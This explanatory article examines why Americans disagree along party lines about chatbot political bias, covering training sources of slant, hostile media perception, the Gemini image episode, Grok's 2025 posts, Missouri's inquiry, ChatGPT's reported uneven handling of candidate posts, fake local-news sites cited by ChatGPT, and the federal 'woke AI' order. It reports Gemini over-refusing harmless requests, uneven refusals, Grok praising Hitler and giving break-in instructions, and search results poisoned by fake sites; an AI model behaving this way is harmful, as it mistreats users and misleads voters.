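# Political polarization of public judgments about chatbot bias

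## Why people disagree about what a biased chatbot is

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok answer questions on many subjects, including elections, taxes and abortion. Each runs on a large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict which words come next. Users began accusing the chatbots of political bias within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Since 2024 the accusations have increasingly followed party lines in the United States. In July 2025 President Donald Trump issued an executive order against "woke AI" in the federal government.

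In *AI's Political Architecture*, the political scientist Andy Hall estimates from a survey he ran with co-authors that one in five Americans already asks ChatGPT about politics. He also notes that the country has no agreed idea of what a trustworthy political answer looks like. (Hall is a paid adviser to Meta and a16z crypto, on matters he describes as unrelated to this research.) A conduct standard is a rule or shared expectation by which people judge whether a chatbot's behavior is acceptable. The country has many of these but no shared standard, meaning one that most people in both major parties would accept and apply in the same way. Agreeing on how to apply a standard is probably harder than agreeing to accept it, since two people can both demand fairness and still disagree about which answers are fair.

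### Where a political answer comes from

ChatGPT's answer on gun control is shaped by several stages of development rather than written by OpenAI's staff. Slant, a tendency to favor one party or ideology over another, can enter at any stage. OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) describes two main steps. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from a vast collection that includes parts of the internet, and picks up grammar, facts and some of the text's biases. In the second step, now usually called post-training, the developer adjusts the model with narrower material, including people's ratings of its possible answers.

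The political text used to train language models leans left, at least where outsiders can inspect it. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled documents from the published training sets of three open models and used two other language models to classify them as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Only about 5 percent of the pre-training documents took a political side. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every set, by ratios from about 1.7 to 6.3, with the highest in a post-training set. The models' stances on 239 policy statements from European voting guides closely matched those in the training documents, with a correlation of 0.88 across eight policy issues. This correlation can't show that the documents caused the stances, and it concerns open models rather than ChatGPT or Gemini.

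Human ratings can also add slant. Developers often train a second program, a reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer, then adjust the chatbot to score well with it. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) found that every open-source reward model tested gave higher scores to left-leaning statements than to right-leaning ones. Reward models trained only to prefer true statements did the same in 11 of 12 cases, so a developer that collected only judgments of fact could still end up with slant. Ratings also depend on who gives them. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), conservative participants rated model responses as 27.9 percent more sensitive and 27 percent more emotionally aware than liberal participants did.

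Another experiment suggests that slant comes mostly from post-training. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared seven open models before and after post-training by asking which of two countries had acted more justifiably in invented incidents, such as the shooting down of a military aircraft. Six of the seven started out near neutral. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 showed no significant leaning on China before post-training and afterward favored China at odds of roughly 18 to 1. The experiment tested preferences between countries, not political parties, and Bladon and Bent concede that the earlier versions may have had preferences that a multiple-choice test didn't reveal. Their result and the correlation that Ceron and colleagues found can both be right, but the main source of partisan slant remains an open question. Readers can't tell from a slanted answer whether the developer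 wanted the slant, tolerated it or never noticed it.

Developers also give chatbots written instructions in addition to training them. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, which lays out how its models should behave, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes it as a target that current models do not fully meet. Some of its rules are fixed, while others are defaults that users can change. Objectivity is a default, so a user who explicitly asks for a one-sided speech can have one. Developers also write system prompts, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before the user's first message. A new system prompt can change a chatbot's political answers without any retraining, which is why OpenAI has promised never to use one to intentionally compromise ChatGPT's objectivity.

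### How an outcry becomes a rule

OpenAI's policy applies only to OpenAI, and no written standard for political answers has the backing of both parties. Without such a standard, developers rely partly on public complaints to learn what people find unacceptable. They can't foresee every question, so they change some answers only after those answers cause an uproar. When Gemini declined in February 2024 to say whether Hitler had harmed society more than Elon Musk's tweets, Google quickly fixed the problem.

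OpenAI is fairly open about responding to public criticism. It wrote its 2023 explanation after users had shared answers that they considered politically biased or offensive. Its 2026 account lists public issues and feedback first among the things that usually prompt changes to the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) includes protection from "legal and reputational harm" among the company's goals, which gives the company a reason to care about an outcry even when it thinks the critics are wrong.

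Complaints are a poor sample of public opinion about chatbot bias. In *The Hostile Media Phenomenon*, Vallone, Ross and Lepper (1985) noted that partisans who are satisfied with press coverage rarely say so, and that some who protest are simply pushing for more favorable treatment. A developer that relies on complaints will likewise hear mostly from people who are angry or who complain strategically. If most of them belong to one party at a given time, members of the other party have some reason to see any change made in response as a concession.

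### Three complaints under one word

People disagree partly because they use the word "bias" for at least three faults: discrimination (unequal treatment of social groups), slant and factual error. *Ask ChatGPT* (2025), a paper of advice for chatbot users, defines a biased output as one that deviates from the truth, often by reflecting the views of a particular group, culture or ideology. This definition does not distinguish between the three faults.

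Suppose a user asks about a bill in her state legislature and a chatbot replies: "The bill would require photo identification at the polls. It would deter fraud and raise trust in elections, at a cost of $2 million. Hispanic voters may need help to understand the new rules." One reader supports the bill and accepts the figure, but objects that the last sentence treats Hispanic voters as slow. Another doesn't object to that sentence or the figure, but is bothered that the answer lists the bill's benefits and leaves out every argument against it. A budget analyst objects only to the figure, because the official estimate is $12 million. Any of them might post the answer online as an example of a biased chatbot.

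These complaints have to be checked in different ways. The analyst can point to a document. The reader who sees slant needs some idea of what a fair summary would have included, and people disagree about that. Discrimination often doesn't show in a single answer, so an investigator has to compare what the chatbot says to, or about, people of different races or sexes. The complaints can also overlap. The low cost estimate happens to help the bill's supporters, so the error may look like slant, and if the developer rewrites the sentence about Hispanic voters, someone may see slant in the new version.

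Democratic politicians have mostly raised the complaint about discrimination. In December 2025 Senator Ed Markey and other Democrats reintroduced the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, which would ban algorithms that discriminate by traits such as race or sex and require independent audits. GBH's *Markey reintroduces legislation to combat bias in artificial intelligence* (2025) names ChatGPT as one of the tools the sponsors have in mind. But Representative Jayapal's office, in *Jayapal, Markey, Clarke, Lee Reintroduce AI Civil Rights Act* (2025), emphasizes algorithms that help make critical decisions in people's lives, which is a different concern from political conversation.

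Complaints about slant have come mostly from Republican politicians, some of whom treat remedies for discrimination as evidence of slant. According to Engadget's *House GOP subpoenas tech companies over AI 'censorship pressure' from Biden administration*, Representative Jim Jordan demanded that sixteen companies hand over their communications with the Biden administration about limiting "harmful bias" and "algorithmic discrimination". His committee wanted to know whether the administration had tried to censor AI. The two parties can therefore disagree about whether the same effort reduces bias or causes it.

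Democrats sometimes complain about political slant too. In a letter to AI companies that his office published, Senator Markey, a Democrat, complained about slant and cited a statement by Grok that xAI had tried to train it to appeal to the right. A chatbot's account of its own training is weak evidence, but Markey's complaint mirrors the familiar Republican one that chatbots favor the left.

### Perceived slant and the 1985 study

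Perceived slant is the slant readers report seeing in an answer, whether or not an expert or automated test would find it. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, measured people's general impression of ChatGPT with a five-point question that ran from "strong left-wing bias" through "relatively neutral" to "strong right-wing bias". Such impressions can depend on things outside any answer, such as a party cue, which is a signal people use to judge a source or position by the party it belongs to. DiGiuseppe and Robison gave some participants a party cue by showing them a picture of Sam Altman, a founder of OpenAI, with a politician from the party those participants opposed.

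Neutrality means not favoring a side on a contested political question, but people disagree about what that requires. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* describes a default of objectivity, in which the chatbot helps users explore several perspectives instead of giving them a single answer. Equal treatment instead means answering matching requests from opposite political sides with the same care, depth and willingness. Other people want each side's claims to get the same space, but this becomes false balance when an answer presents two claims as equally supported even though the evidence clearly favors one.

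Even people who agree on a definition of bias might disagree about whether a chatbot is biased, because opposed partisans can each see the same coverage as biased against their own side. Psychologists call this hostile media perception. In the classic study, Vallone and colleagues recruited 144 Stanford students in the weeks after militiamen massacred civilians in the Sabra and Shatila refugee camps in Beirut in September 1982. Sixty-eight students described themselves as pro-Israeli, 27 as pro-Arab and 49 as neutral or mixed. All of them watched the same 36 minutes of national network news, in six segments that dealt largely with Israel's responsibility for the deaths.

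The students then rated the coverage on a scale from 1 (strongly biased against Israel) through 5 (fair) to 9 (strongly biased in Israel's favor). The pro-Israeli students gave it an average of 2.9 and the pro-Arab students 6.7. The two groups also disagreed about what the programs had contained. Pro-Arab students reported that 42 percent of the references to Israel were favorable and 26 percent unfavorable, while pro-Israeli students put the figures at 16 and 57 percent. Each group expected the broadcasts to turn undecided viewers against its own side.

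Different recollections explained only part of the disagreement, because the groups still differed about whether the coverage was fair when the researchers statistically controlled for perceived content. A viewer who believes that the truth lies almost entirely on one side will find a balanced report biased even if he remembers it perfectly, which makes it hard to use balance as a shared standard. Within both partisan groups, the students who considered themselves better informed saw more hostility in the coverage.

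The study had no independent measure of fairness, so it could not determine which side was right. The neutral students averaged 3.8, closer to the pro-Israeli view, but the better-informed among them fell about midway between the two camps.

The effect isn't universal either. Three days before the 1980 presidential election, the same researchers telephoned 160 registered voters, and 66 percent said the media had generally been fair. Of those who saw favoritism, 89 percent said it worked against their own candidate. Yet when the researchers later asked Carter and Reagan supporters to rate particular articles, they found no general tendency to see hostile bias. Few of those supporters still cared much about the election, and the researchers looked for an issue that people felt more strongly about.

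It is unclear whether chatbots are such an issue. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, run in December 2025 and January 2026, most participants who received no message about bias held no strong opinion of ChatGPT's politics. Also, the Stanford students all saw the same tape, whereas two people who ask a chatbot similar questions may get differently worded answers, so some of their disagreement may be about different answers.

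### Facts, values and who may decide

People sometimes disagree about a chatbot's answer because they disagree about the facts, and then evidence can help. In his letter, Markey treats much of the Republican complaint as a factual dispute, arguing that Republicans "mistake fact-based outcomes for bias against conservatives". If he is right about a particular answer, the remedy is to show the facts, although the Stanford result suggests that this is unlikely to satisfy everyone quickly.

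Other disagreements are about values. Hall et al. asked several models whether the United States should abolish the death penalty. Figures on cost or wrongful convictions are relevant, but people who accept the same figures can still answer differently. OpenAI acknowledged in its 2026 account that many of the situations its models face have no single morally correct answer that everyone can agree on.

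People can also dispute who has the authority to decide. Markey argues in his letter that the federal government should not use its purchasing power to press companies into adopting political viewpoints. Someone could agree with him and still find every answer from the resulting chatbot accurate and balanced. Someone else may accept a company's right to set its own policy but dislike nearly every answer that policy produces.

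There are four main answers to who should decide what counts as bias. Government could set the standard, much as the Fairness Doctrine required licensed broadcasters from 1949 to 1987 to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views. Developers could set it through their own written policies, training and tests, roughly as they do now. Ordinary readers could set it by rating the slant of chatbots' answers, with developers adjusting their models in response. Hall favors this approach. Or there could be no common standard, and users could each choose or adjust a chatbot to suit themselves. American newspaper readers once had a similar choice. Hall cites research by the economists Gentzkow, Glaeser and Goldin, who found that in 1870 almost 90 percent of the urban dailies covering politics advertised a party connection.

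## How complaints about Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT became party issues

The argument over who should decide grew out of specific answers that Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT gave between February 2024 and the end of 2026. Critics used these answers to make accusations against the companies behind the chatbots. Some would probably have complained whichever party an answer had hurt, while others objected mainly because of the politician involved.

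### Gemini's images of people

In early February 2024, Google let Gemini create images of people. Within three weeks, users were sharing pictures with serious historical errors. MobileSyrup (2024) reported that Gemini drew racially diverse groups when users asked for German soldiers of the Nazi era, and that it added non-white people to pictures of the Founding Fathers. Gizmodo (2024) also described images of Black Vikings and an apparent refusal to show white people.

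Some users accused Gemini's image generator of anti-white bias, according to Value the Markets' *Google says its AI image-generator would sometimes 'overcompensate' for diversity*. Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* described images that often downplayed or even ignored white people. People can check the historical accuracy of Gemini's picture of a 1943 German army unit by comparing it with photographs. Refusing to draw white people is a separate fault, unequal treatment by race. Complaints that algorithms treat races unequally usually come from Democratic politicians, but this one came largely from conservatives.

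Google conceded most of the facts. Raghavan (2024), the senior vice president responsible, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because a user who asks for a picture of football players probably doesn't want only one ethnicity. The tuning made no exception for requests where a range was obviously wrong, which accounts for the soldiers. The refusals happened because the model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and classed some harmless requests as sensitive. Raghavan called the results "embarrassing and wrong" but denied that Google had wanted Gemini to refuse to depict any group.

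Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people on February 22, and Raghavan promised extensive testing before the feature returned. His account is the company's own, and outsiders couldn't inspect the tuning to check it. A conservative could accept his account in full and still say that only a company with progressive politics would have tuned the feature that way and failed to notice the result.

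Liberals had no obvious reason to defend images of Black Nazi soldiers, but most seem not to have complained about them, and prominent critics on the left are hard to find. We therefore can't tell from this case whether people in both parties would have condemned the images if the complaint hadn't included a charge of anti-white bias.

### Grok's replies in May and July 2025

Musk, who owns xAI, offered Grok as an alternative to "woke" chatbots. Within two weeks of its launch, conservatives were complaining to him about its liberal answers, according to *The Right's "Liberal Bias" Con Is Alive and Well*, a New Republic opinion piece by a former employee of the liberal watchdog Media Matters. When the psychologist Jordan Peterson called Grok nearly as woke as ChatGPT, Musk blamed the internet text Grok was trained on and promised that it would improve.

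On May 14, 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, in public replies to unrelated questions on X, Musk's social network. That month it also wrote that it was skeptical that six million Jews had died in the Holocaust. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" and promised new checks to prevent anyone from changing Grok's prompts without review. In the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), published by Senator Hickenlooper's office, members of Congress later asked what those checks were.

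They were asking because of Grok's posts in July. On July 4 Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". On July 8 Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic remarks about people with Jewish surnames. It also wrote rape fantasies about a particular X user and gave instructions for breaking into his home. *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Sound the Alarm* (2025), from Congressman Gottheimer's office, reproduces many of the posts. In several of them Grok attributed its new behavior to "Elon's recent tweaks", which had supposedly turned down its "woke filters".

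Grok's own account would be weak evidence by itself, but xAI's explanation partly matched it. In a public apology on July 12, the company blamed instructions for Grok to match the tone of the post it was answering and not to be afraid of offending politically correct people. xAI said the instructions had been active for about 16 hours and that it had removed them. In a later letter to Congress, which Jewish Insider obtained, the company blamed an "unintended update" to Grok's code. That may be true of the Hitler posts, but the general direction of the changes is harder to call unintended, because the July update also explicitly permitted politically incorrect claims as long as Grok stuck to facts.

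Musk had publicly pushed for such changes, which answered a complaint from one political side. In June, Grok told a user that right-wing political violence in the United States had been deadlier than left-wing violence. Musk replied that Grok was "parroting legacy media" and that xAI was working on it. In July, when a user asked for the biggest threat to Western civilization, Grok named misinformation and disinformation. Musk apologized for the "idiotic response" and promised a fix by morning. By the next day, xAI had changed Grok's answer to low fertility.

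Complaints about the Hitler posts came from both parties, but mostly from Democrats. Twenty House members signed a letter to Musk led by the Democrats Tom Suozzi and Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Don Bacon. Bacon was the only Republican signer, going by the party labels in Jewish Insider's *Lawmakers demand answers from Musk over antisemitic Grok AI screeds* (2025). The July 21 letter published by Hickenlooper's office had sixteen signers from the two chambers, including two Republicans, Senator James Lankford of Oklahoma and Representative Chris Smith of New Jersey. One Democrat signed both letters, so 32 Democrats and three Republicans signed at least one.

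The three Republican signatures show that the objections didn't come only from Democrats, but not that the Republican Party as a whole objected. They also don't show whether other Republicans disagreed, preferred not to criticize Musk or were never asked. Coverage by the conservative outlet Newsmax is some evidence of wider agreement. Its *Lawmakers Confront Musk Over Grok's Antisemitic Language* (2025) reports the second letter without defending Grok and puts Lankford and Smith at the head of the critics.

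The House members' main objections didn't depend on party. They wrote that the posts glorified hatred, antisemitic conspiracies and sexual violence, and they worried that children had seen them. They asked what xAI had altered, whether it had trained Grok on Nazi propaganda, and why anyone should blame weak moderation rather than the model. A Republican could have signed all of that, but might have hesitated over a sentence that said the posts continued X's "long and troubling record" of enabling antisemitism, because it extends the charge from one chatbot to Musk's whole platform.

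Agreement about the posts didn't extend to what should be done about them. Within days the Pentagon announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million. Jewish Insider's *Jewish Democrats press Pentagon about Grok contract after antisemitic meltdown* (2025) describes a letter to Defense Secretary Hegseth that questioned the deal and warned about the "whims of an unaccountable CEO". This time every signer was a Democrat. By then the argument was at least as much about Musk and the administration as about Grok's posts.

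### Missouri's inquiry into rankings of Trump

The day after Grok praised Hitler, Missouri's Republican attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to four other companies about antisemitism, complaining that their chatbots had been unfair to President Trump.

The inquiry began with a test by MRC Free Speech America (2025), part of the conservative Media Research Center. On June 23, 2025, the group asked six chatbots to rank the last five presidents from best to worst "specifically in regards to antisemitism". Gemini, ChatGPT and Meta AI put Trump last. Grok and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek put him first, and Microsoft's Copilot refused to answer. The group reported one response from each chatbot.

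Someone could get the facts right and still be unsure how to rank presidents on antisemitism, because the ranking could be based on a president's remarks, his policies or the number of antisemitic incidents while he was in office. MRC's writers defended Trump by his policies, such as moving the American embassy to Jerusalem, and criticized Biden partly by the number of incidents, which rose from 2,026 in 2020 to 9,354 in 2024. Some of the chatbots relied on remarks instead, including Trump's comment about "very fine people on both sides" after the 2017 white-nationalist rally in Charlottesville. MRC calls the usual reading of that comment a hoax, because Trump also condemned neo-Nazis. JTA's *After AI chatbots rank Trump low on antisemitism* adds that chatbots cited the slur "shylock" and the white nationalist Nick Fuentes.

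Bailey (2025) treated the ranking as a matter of fact, arguing in his letter to Microsoft that the answers disregarded "objective historical facts". He suggested that the company might be deceiving consumers under Missouri's consumer-protection law, the Merchandising Practices Act, by presenting its chatbot as unbiased, and that it could lose the federal immunity that protects websites hosting other people's content. He asked whether Microsoft had ever designed its algorithms to disfavor anyone for their politics, and demanded all its records on why the chatbot had ranked Trump unfavorably. He also sent letters to Google, OpenAI and Meta.

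Bailey's office asked Microsoft for internal documents about an answer that Copilot apparently never gave. Its letter wrongly listed Copilot among the three chatbots that had ranked Trump last. According to the test the letter cites, Copilot declined to rank anyone. The office's own press release, *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*, names only ChatGPT, Meta AI and Gemini as having ranked him last.

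In the press release, Bailey promised to fight a "new wave of censorship targeted at our President". Critics thought he was attempting censorship himself. In Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump*, Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor, said it was ridiculous to call a ranking fraudulent because Trump wasn't at the top. Genevieve Lakier of the University of Chicago said that an attorney general may enforce consumer law but may not threaten companies with it to change how their products rank a president. Bailey had helped bring a lawsuit accusing the Biden administration of pressuring social networks over what their users could post.

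The objections came from libertarians and free-speech advocates as well as liberals. Brown's *Missouri Harasses AI Companies Over Chatbots Dissing Glorious Leader Trump* (2025) ran in the libertarian magazine Reason. The free-speech group FIRE, in *Why we shouldn't let the government hit mute on AI speech*, described the letter as an example of officials pressing developers to change answers to suit the officials' political preferences.

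OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft declined to comment to Platformer or didn't respond, and it isn't clear whether any of the four companies changed an answer because of the letters. Bailey had sent nothing to xAI when Platformer published its article, even though he said he was concerned about antisemitism and Grok had just praised Hitler. This omission is the best evidence that he applied his standard selectively. It doesn't prove that the rankings were fair, but Democrats had little reason to see the inquiry as a neutral defense of accuracy.

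### ChatGPT and the candidates

In January 2026 an X user posted a screenshot in which ChatGPT declined a request to "convince me to vote for Donald Trump" but made a detailed case for Kamala Harris. The user called for an investigation into election interference, and Musk replied "True". Livemint's *Did ChatGPT convince users to vote for Kamala Harris?* reports that another user got a pro-Trump answer to a similar request. Someone else asked whether the two original requests had been made in the same form, at the same time and to the same version of ChatGPT. Livemint didn't verify the screenshot. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time, so he had reasons to agree that were unrelated to neutrality.

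The same month, Katie Miller, a Trump supporter married to the presidential adviser Stephen Miller, called OpenAI "Woke AI" without citing any of its chatbot's answers. She was objecting to the company's hiring of Ann O'Leary, a former adviser to Hillary Clinton and chief of staff to California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom. The Decoder's *OpenAI CMO responds to "Woke AI" accusations* reports that OpenAI's head of marketing responded by saying she was a longtime Republican and pointing out that the company's co-founder Greg Brockman and his wife had given $25 million to Trump's movement. Both women treated the politics of OpenAI's staff as evidence about the product, but neither a politically balanced staff nor a large donation would show that ChatGPT gives balanced answers.

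On September 12, 2026, Erica Knight, a conservative publicist who has worked for FBI Director Kash Patel, complained that ChatGPT "favors Newsom and censors JD". She had asked it to improve a promotional post about Vice President JD Vance. The Western Journal's *Watch as AI Model Refuses Request to Help JD Vance* reported that ChatGPT offered to write a neutral, sourced post about his record but said it couldn't "strengthen a political endorsement". When she gave it a promotional post about Newsom, it returned a polished version calling him a formidable candidate for 2028.

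If the two requests matched, ChatGPT should have polished both posts or declined both, and a Democrat should be able to see that as easily as a Republican. But no one appears to have published a repeat of Knight's requests, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have explained the difference or announced a change. Other users replied with similar stories. One said that ChatGPT had refused to supply a Bible verse but had readily quoted the Quran, and another said that the AI in his browser wouldn't give him voter demographics for New York. Neither had tried to repeat Knight's requests.

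### The midterms and after

The best-documented case of the 2026 midterm campaign involved ChatGPT's sources. Less than two weeks before the election, NPR reporters asked ChatGPT which House candidates in Michigan's 4th district cared about affordability. It put the Democrat Sean McCann first and cited a website called the Kalamazoo Beacon. NPR's *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (2026) explains that the Beacon looked like a local newspaper but had published only 16 stories, all about McCann. It was one of ten such sites, each promoting one Democrat in a competitive House race. A security firm linked them to a larger group of 37 sites that mostly promoted Democrats. According to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026), ChatGPT cited the network in 19 of NPR's test responses, about half.

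NPR couldn't find out who ran the sites, and the House Democrats' campaign committee and one of the candidates denied involvement. By the next day, the conservative site Hot Air had blamed Democrats. Its article *NPR Reveals Democrat Scheme to Rig AIs Into Deceiving Voters* (2026) argues that Democrats have deep connections in the technology industry and had worked out how to "poison AI". Someone clearly did build the sites to help Democrats, but NPR's reporting contains no evidence that OpenAI helped. A chatbot that searches the web can pick up a fake newspaper's claims without having any political slant of its own. Renée DiResta, a Georgetown researcher who studies online influence campaigns, objected to the sites on grounds that either party could use. She told NPR that campaigns will naturally want chatbots to pick up their message, but that posing as a news outlet is deception.

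On December 1, after Republicans did badly in the midterms, Vance said in a speech at Samford University in Alabama that the people who make nearly all powerful AI models, "with the possible exception of Elon Musk", are extremely progressive. He predicted that they would embed their worldview in every answer. According to The New Republic's *JD Vance Says Robots Are Threatening Free Speech in Bizarre Address*, he also warned that without new speech protections from Congress, the next Democratic president would preside over the worst censorship in American history. Vance appealed to both parties for these protections, but his argument, much like Miller's, started from the developers' politics.

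*The Right's "Liberal Bias" Con* replies that Musk is the only owner caught changing a chatbot's answers to fit his own beliefs. The public record of his interventions is stronger evidence than anything Vance offered about the other companies. The results of those interventions were mixed, though. The article cites a *New York Times* analysis in which Grok's answers to more than half of 41 political questions moved right between May and July 11, 2025, while about a third moved left.

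The article argues more broadly that conservatives complain about liberal bias to win concessions, as they did with Facebook and Twitter. Its newest example is Apple's decision in late November to include Newsmax among the news organizations that will supply Siri with information. The author objects that Newsmax paid $67 million to settle a defamation suit by the voting-machine company Dominion, and suspects that companies are trying to appease conservatives. Apple hasn't said why it chose Newsmax, so the motive is a guess. Some conservative complaints may well be tactical, but the theory fits the Gemini case badly, because Google admitted that the critics were right about the images.

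### What a single screenshot can prove

Missouri's inquiry shows how one chatbot's answer can become an accusation against an industry. Meta AI had ranked Trump last partly for "overreach", citing his threat to take away Harvard's tax exemption over allegations of antisemitism. By MRC's own account, Meta AI was criticizing him for opposing antisemitism too aggressively. But MRC's post on X, which the Washington Examiner reproduced, said the chatbots had called Trump "the most anti-Semitic" of the five presidents. Two weeks later, though nobody had asked the question again, Bailey cited the test as a sign of "Big Tech's seeming inability to arrive at the truth".

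Strom's *How NOT to test AI models* called the MRC test woefully inadequate. Knight's comparison was better designed because she tried the same kind of request on both parties, though as far as anyone has reported, she ran it only once. It was a small version of a paired-prompt test, which sends a model the same request from two opposed political positions and compares the answers.

Testing a chatbot once with each party's post isn't enough to show bias, because chatbots usually choose their words with some randomness and can answer the same request differently each time. If ChatGPT refused to polish one endorsement in five, regardless of party, a user who submitted one Republican post and one Democratic post would have a 16 percent chance (0.2 × 0.8) of seeing only the Republican one refused, and the same chance of seeing only the Democratic one refused. If a thousand people tried this,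 about 160 would have a screenshot that seems to prove bias against Republicans, and about 160 would have one that seems to prove bias against Democrats. People who got the same treatment for both posts would have nothing interesting to share, and which of the other screenshots spread would depend largely on what people already suspect.

Repeating the requests would make it much easier to rule out chance. A chatbot that refused a fifth of all endorsements would turn down about four of 20 requests for each candidate. If it refused 15 posts for Vance and one for Newsom, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. For the same reason, NPR's count of 19 responses is stronger evidence than one screenshot of the Kalamazoo Beacon, as are larger tests such as the one Schaul (2026) ran for the *Washington Post* in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*

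A screenshot also rarely includes earlier messages in the conversation, the user's saved settings or the exact version of the model. Small differences in wording can matter too, since a chatbot may treat a request to improve a post's grammar differently from a request to make it more persuasive, whoever the post is about. Being unable to reproduce an answer later doesn't clear the company, which may have changed the answer by then. Musk promised his fix overnight, and Google was similarly quick to change Gemini's answer about Hitler.

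The Western Journal cites a 2023 study by University of East Anglia researchers, which found that ChatGPT favored Democrats. Earlier findings like this make Knight's screenshot more believable than it would be alone. But the study tested a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI had replaced long before September 2026, and the screenshot adds very little to its findings.

A single answer is enough to support some accusations. One authentic post praising Hitler proves that Grok could produce one and that xAI's safeguards let it through, and people can find that alarming without knowing how often it happened. But one post doesn't show which way Grok usually leans. *AI's Political Architecture* describes a study in which Americans rated chatbots' answers to contested political questions weeks after the "MechaHitler" incident. They judged Grok the most left-slanted of the major models.

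### Which complaints depend on party

One simple test of these complaints is to swap the parties and see whether the objection still makes sense. Invented history would still be false if it flattered conservatives. Praise of Hitler would be no better from a chatbot owned by a Democratic donor, and a fake newspaper promoting Republicans would deceive voters just as much. Knight's complaint also passes, provided that somebody can reproduce the behavior, because a Democrat would have the same grievance if a chatbot refused to polish a post about Newsom but polished one about Vance.

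Bailey's complaint mostly fails when the parties are swapped, because he defended "our President" rather than demanding that chatbots apply a stated measure of antisemitism to all five presidents. Democrats might have disputed such a measure but could have recognized the principle. Complaints about whom OpenAI hires and which party its executives support also fail, because they are only about party. The complaint that Gemini is anti-white is harder to judge. The rule that a chatbot shouldn't refuse to depict people of one race has nothing to do with party, and Raghavan endorsed it, but people divide along party lines over whether a developer should deliberately add diversity at all.

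The reactions weren't simply partisan. Both sides seem able to accept a few rules, including rules against fabricating history, praising genocide and helping one candidate while refusing the other, but applying them consistently has been much harder. Only three Republicans signed the letters about Grok, and prominent liberals left the criticism of Gemini mostly to conservatives. A shared standard would require people to enforce these rules against an ally's chatbot, and few politicians did so in these cases. Bacon, Lankford and Smith are the clearest exceptions.

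## The federal view: neutrality as a condition of purchase

Missouri's attorney general used consumer law to challenge how chatbots ranked Trump. The Trump administration has instead used federal purchasing. On July 23, 2025, about two weeks after Grok praised Hitler, Trump signed Executive Order 14319, which limits which language models federal agencies may buy. The order doesn't cover the chatbots people use at home, although several companies that sell to agencies also run those.

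### What the order requires

The White House order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* begins with Trump's reasons for issuing it. He wrote that Americans will rely on AI to learn and get information, and that ideologies built into a model can distort its answers. He called diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) one of the most destructive of these ideologies. His broad definition of DEI in AI includes distorting facts about race or sex and discriminating by either, but also incorporating concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism.

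Trump gave three examples without naming the models. One model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers, evidently a reference to Gemini's images. Another refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but made them for other races. The third told a user not to "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. None of the examples involved a model that leaned right.

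Agencies may buy only language models developed according to two Unbiased AI Principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires models to be nonpartisan tools "that do not manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI". Under this principle, developers may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily find out about them.

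The exception for requests means that an official who asks for the best arguments against a tariff can have a one-sided answer. The exception for accessible judgments is more surprising, because it seems to let a developer build in a political judgment as long as users can see it. Trump told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies spend and manage, to let vendors meet this requirement by disclosing documents such as the system prompt. But the ban on manipulating responses has no such exception, so a vendor that published a system prompt favoring one party might satisfy one sentence of the neutrality principle and violate the other.

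The word "intentionally" also limits the rule. The ban on encoding judgments doesn't cover slant that no one at the company intended. To object to such slant, an agency would have to argue that the model was not a neutral tool.

Each contract must let the agency charge the vendor for decommissioning costs if the agency ends the contract because the vendor broke its terms and failed to fix the problem within a reasonable time. Under a standard provision, Trump's order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government, so a citizen who thinks an agency has bought a biased chatbot can't use the order to sue.

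### From two principles to paperwork

OMB issued its instructions on December 11, 2025, three weeks after the order's deadline. In memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, OMB director Vought (2025) repeated the two principles but left out the words "such as DEI". Axios (2025) noted in *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* that "woke" appears only where the memo cites the order's title, and that the rest reads more like the government's treatment of high-risk contracts.

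Every new solicitation or order for a language model must include requirements on the two principles. Where practicable, agencies should also add these requirements to existing contracts before using an option to extend them. Vought gave agencies until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies and create a way for employees to report answers that violate the principles.

An agency must request four things from every vendor:

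- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which typically summarizes training, known risks and test results
- resources for users, such as tutorials
- a way to send the vendor feedback about answers that violate the principles

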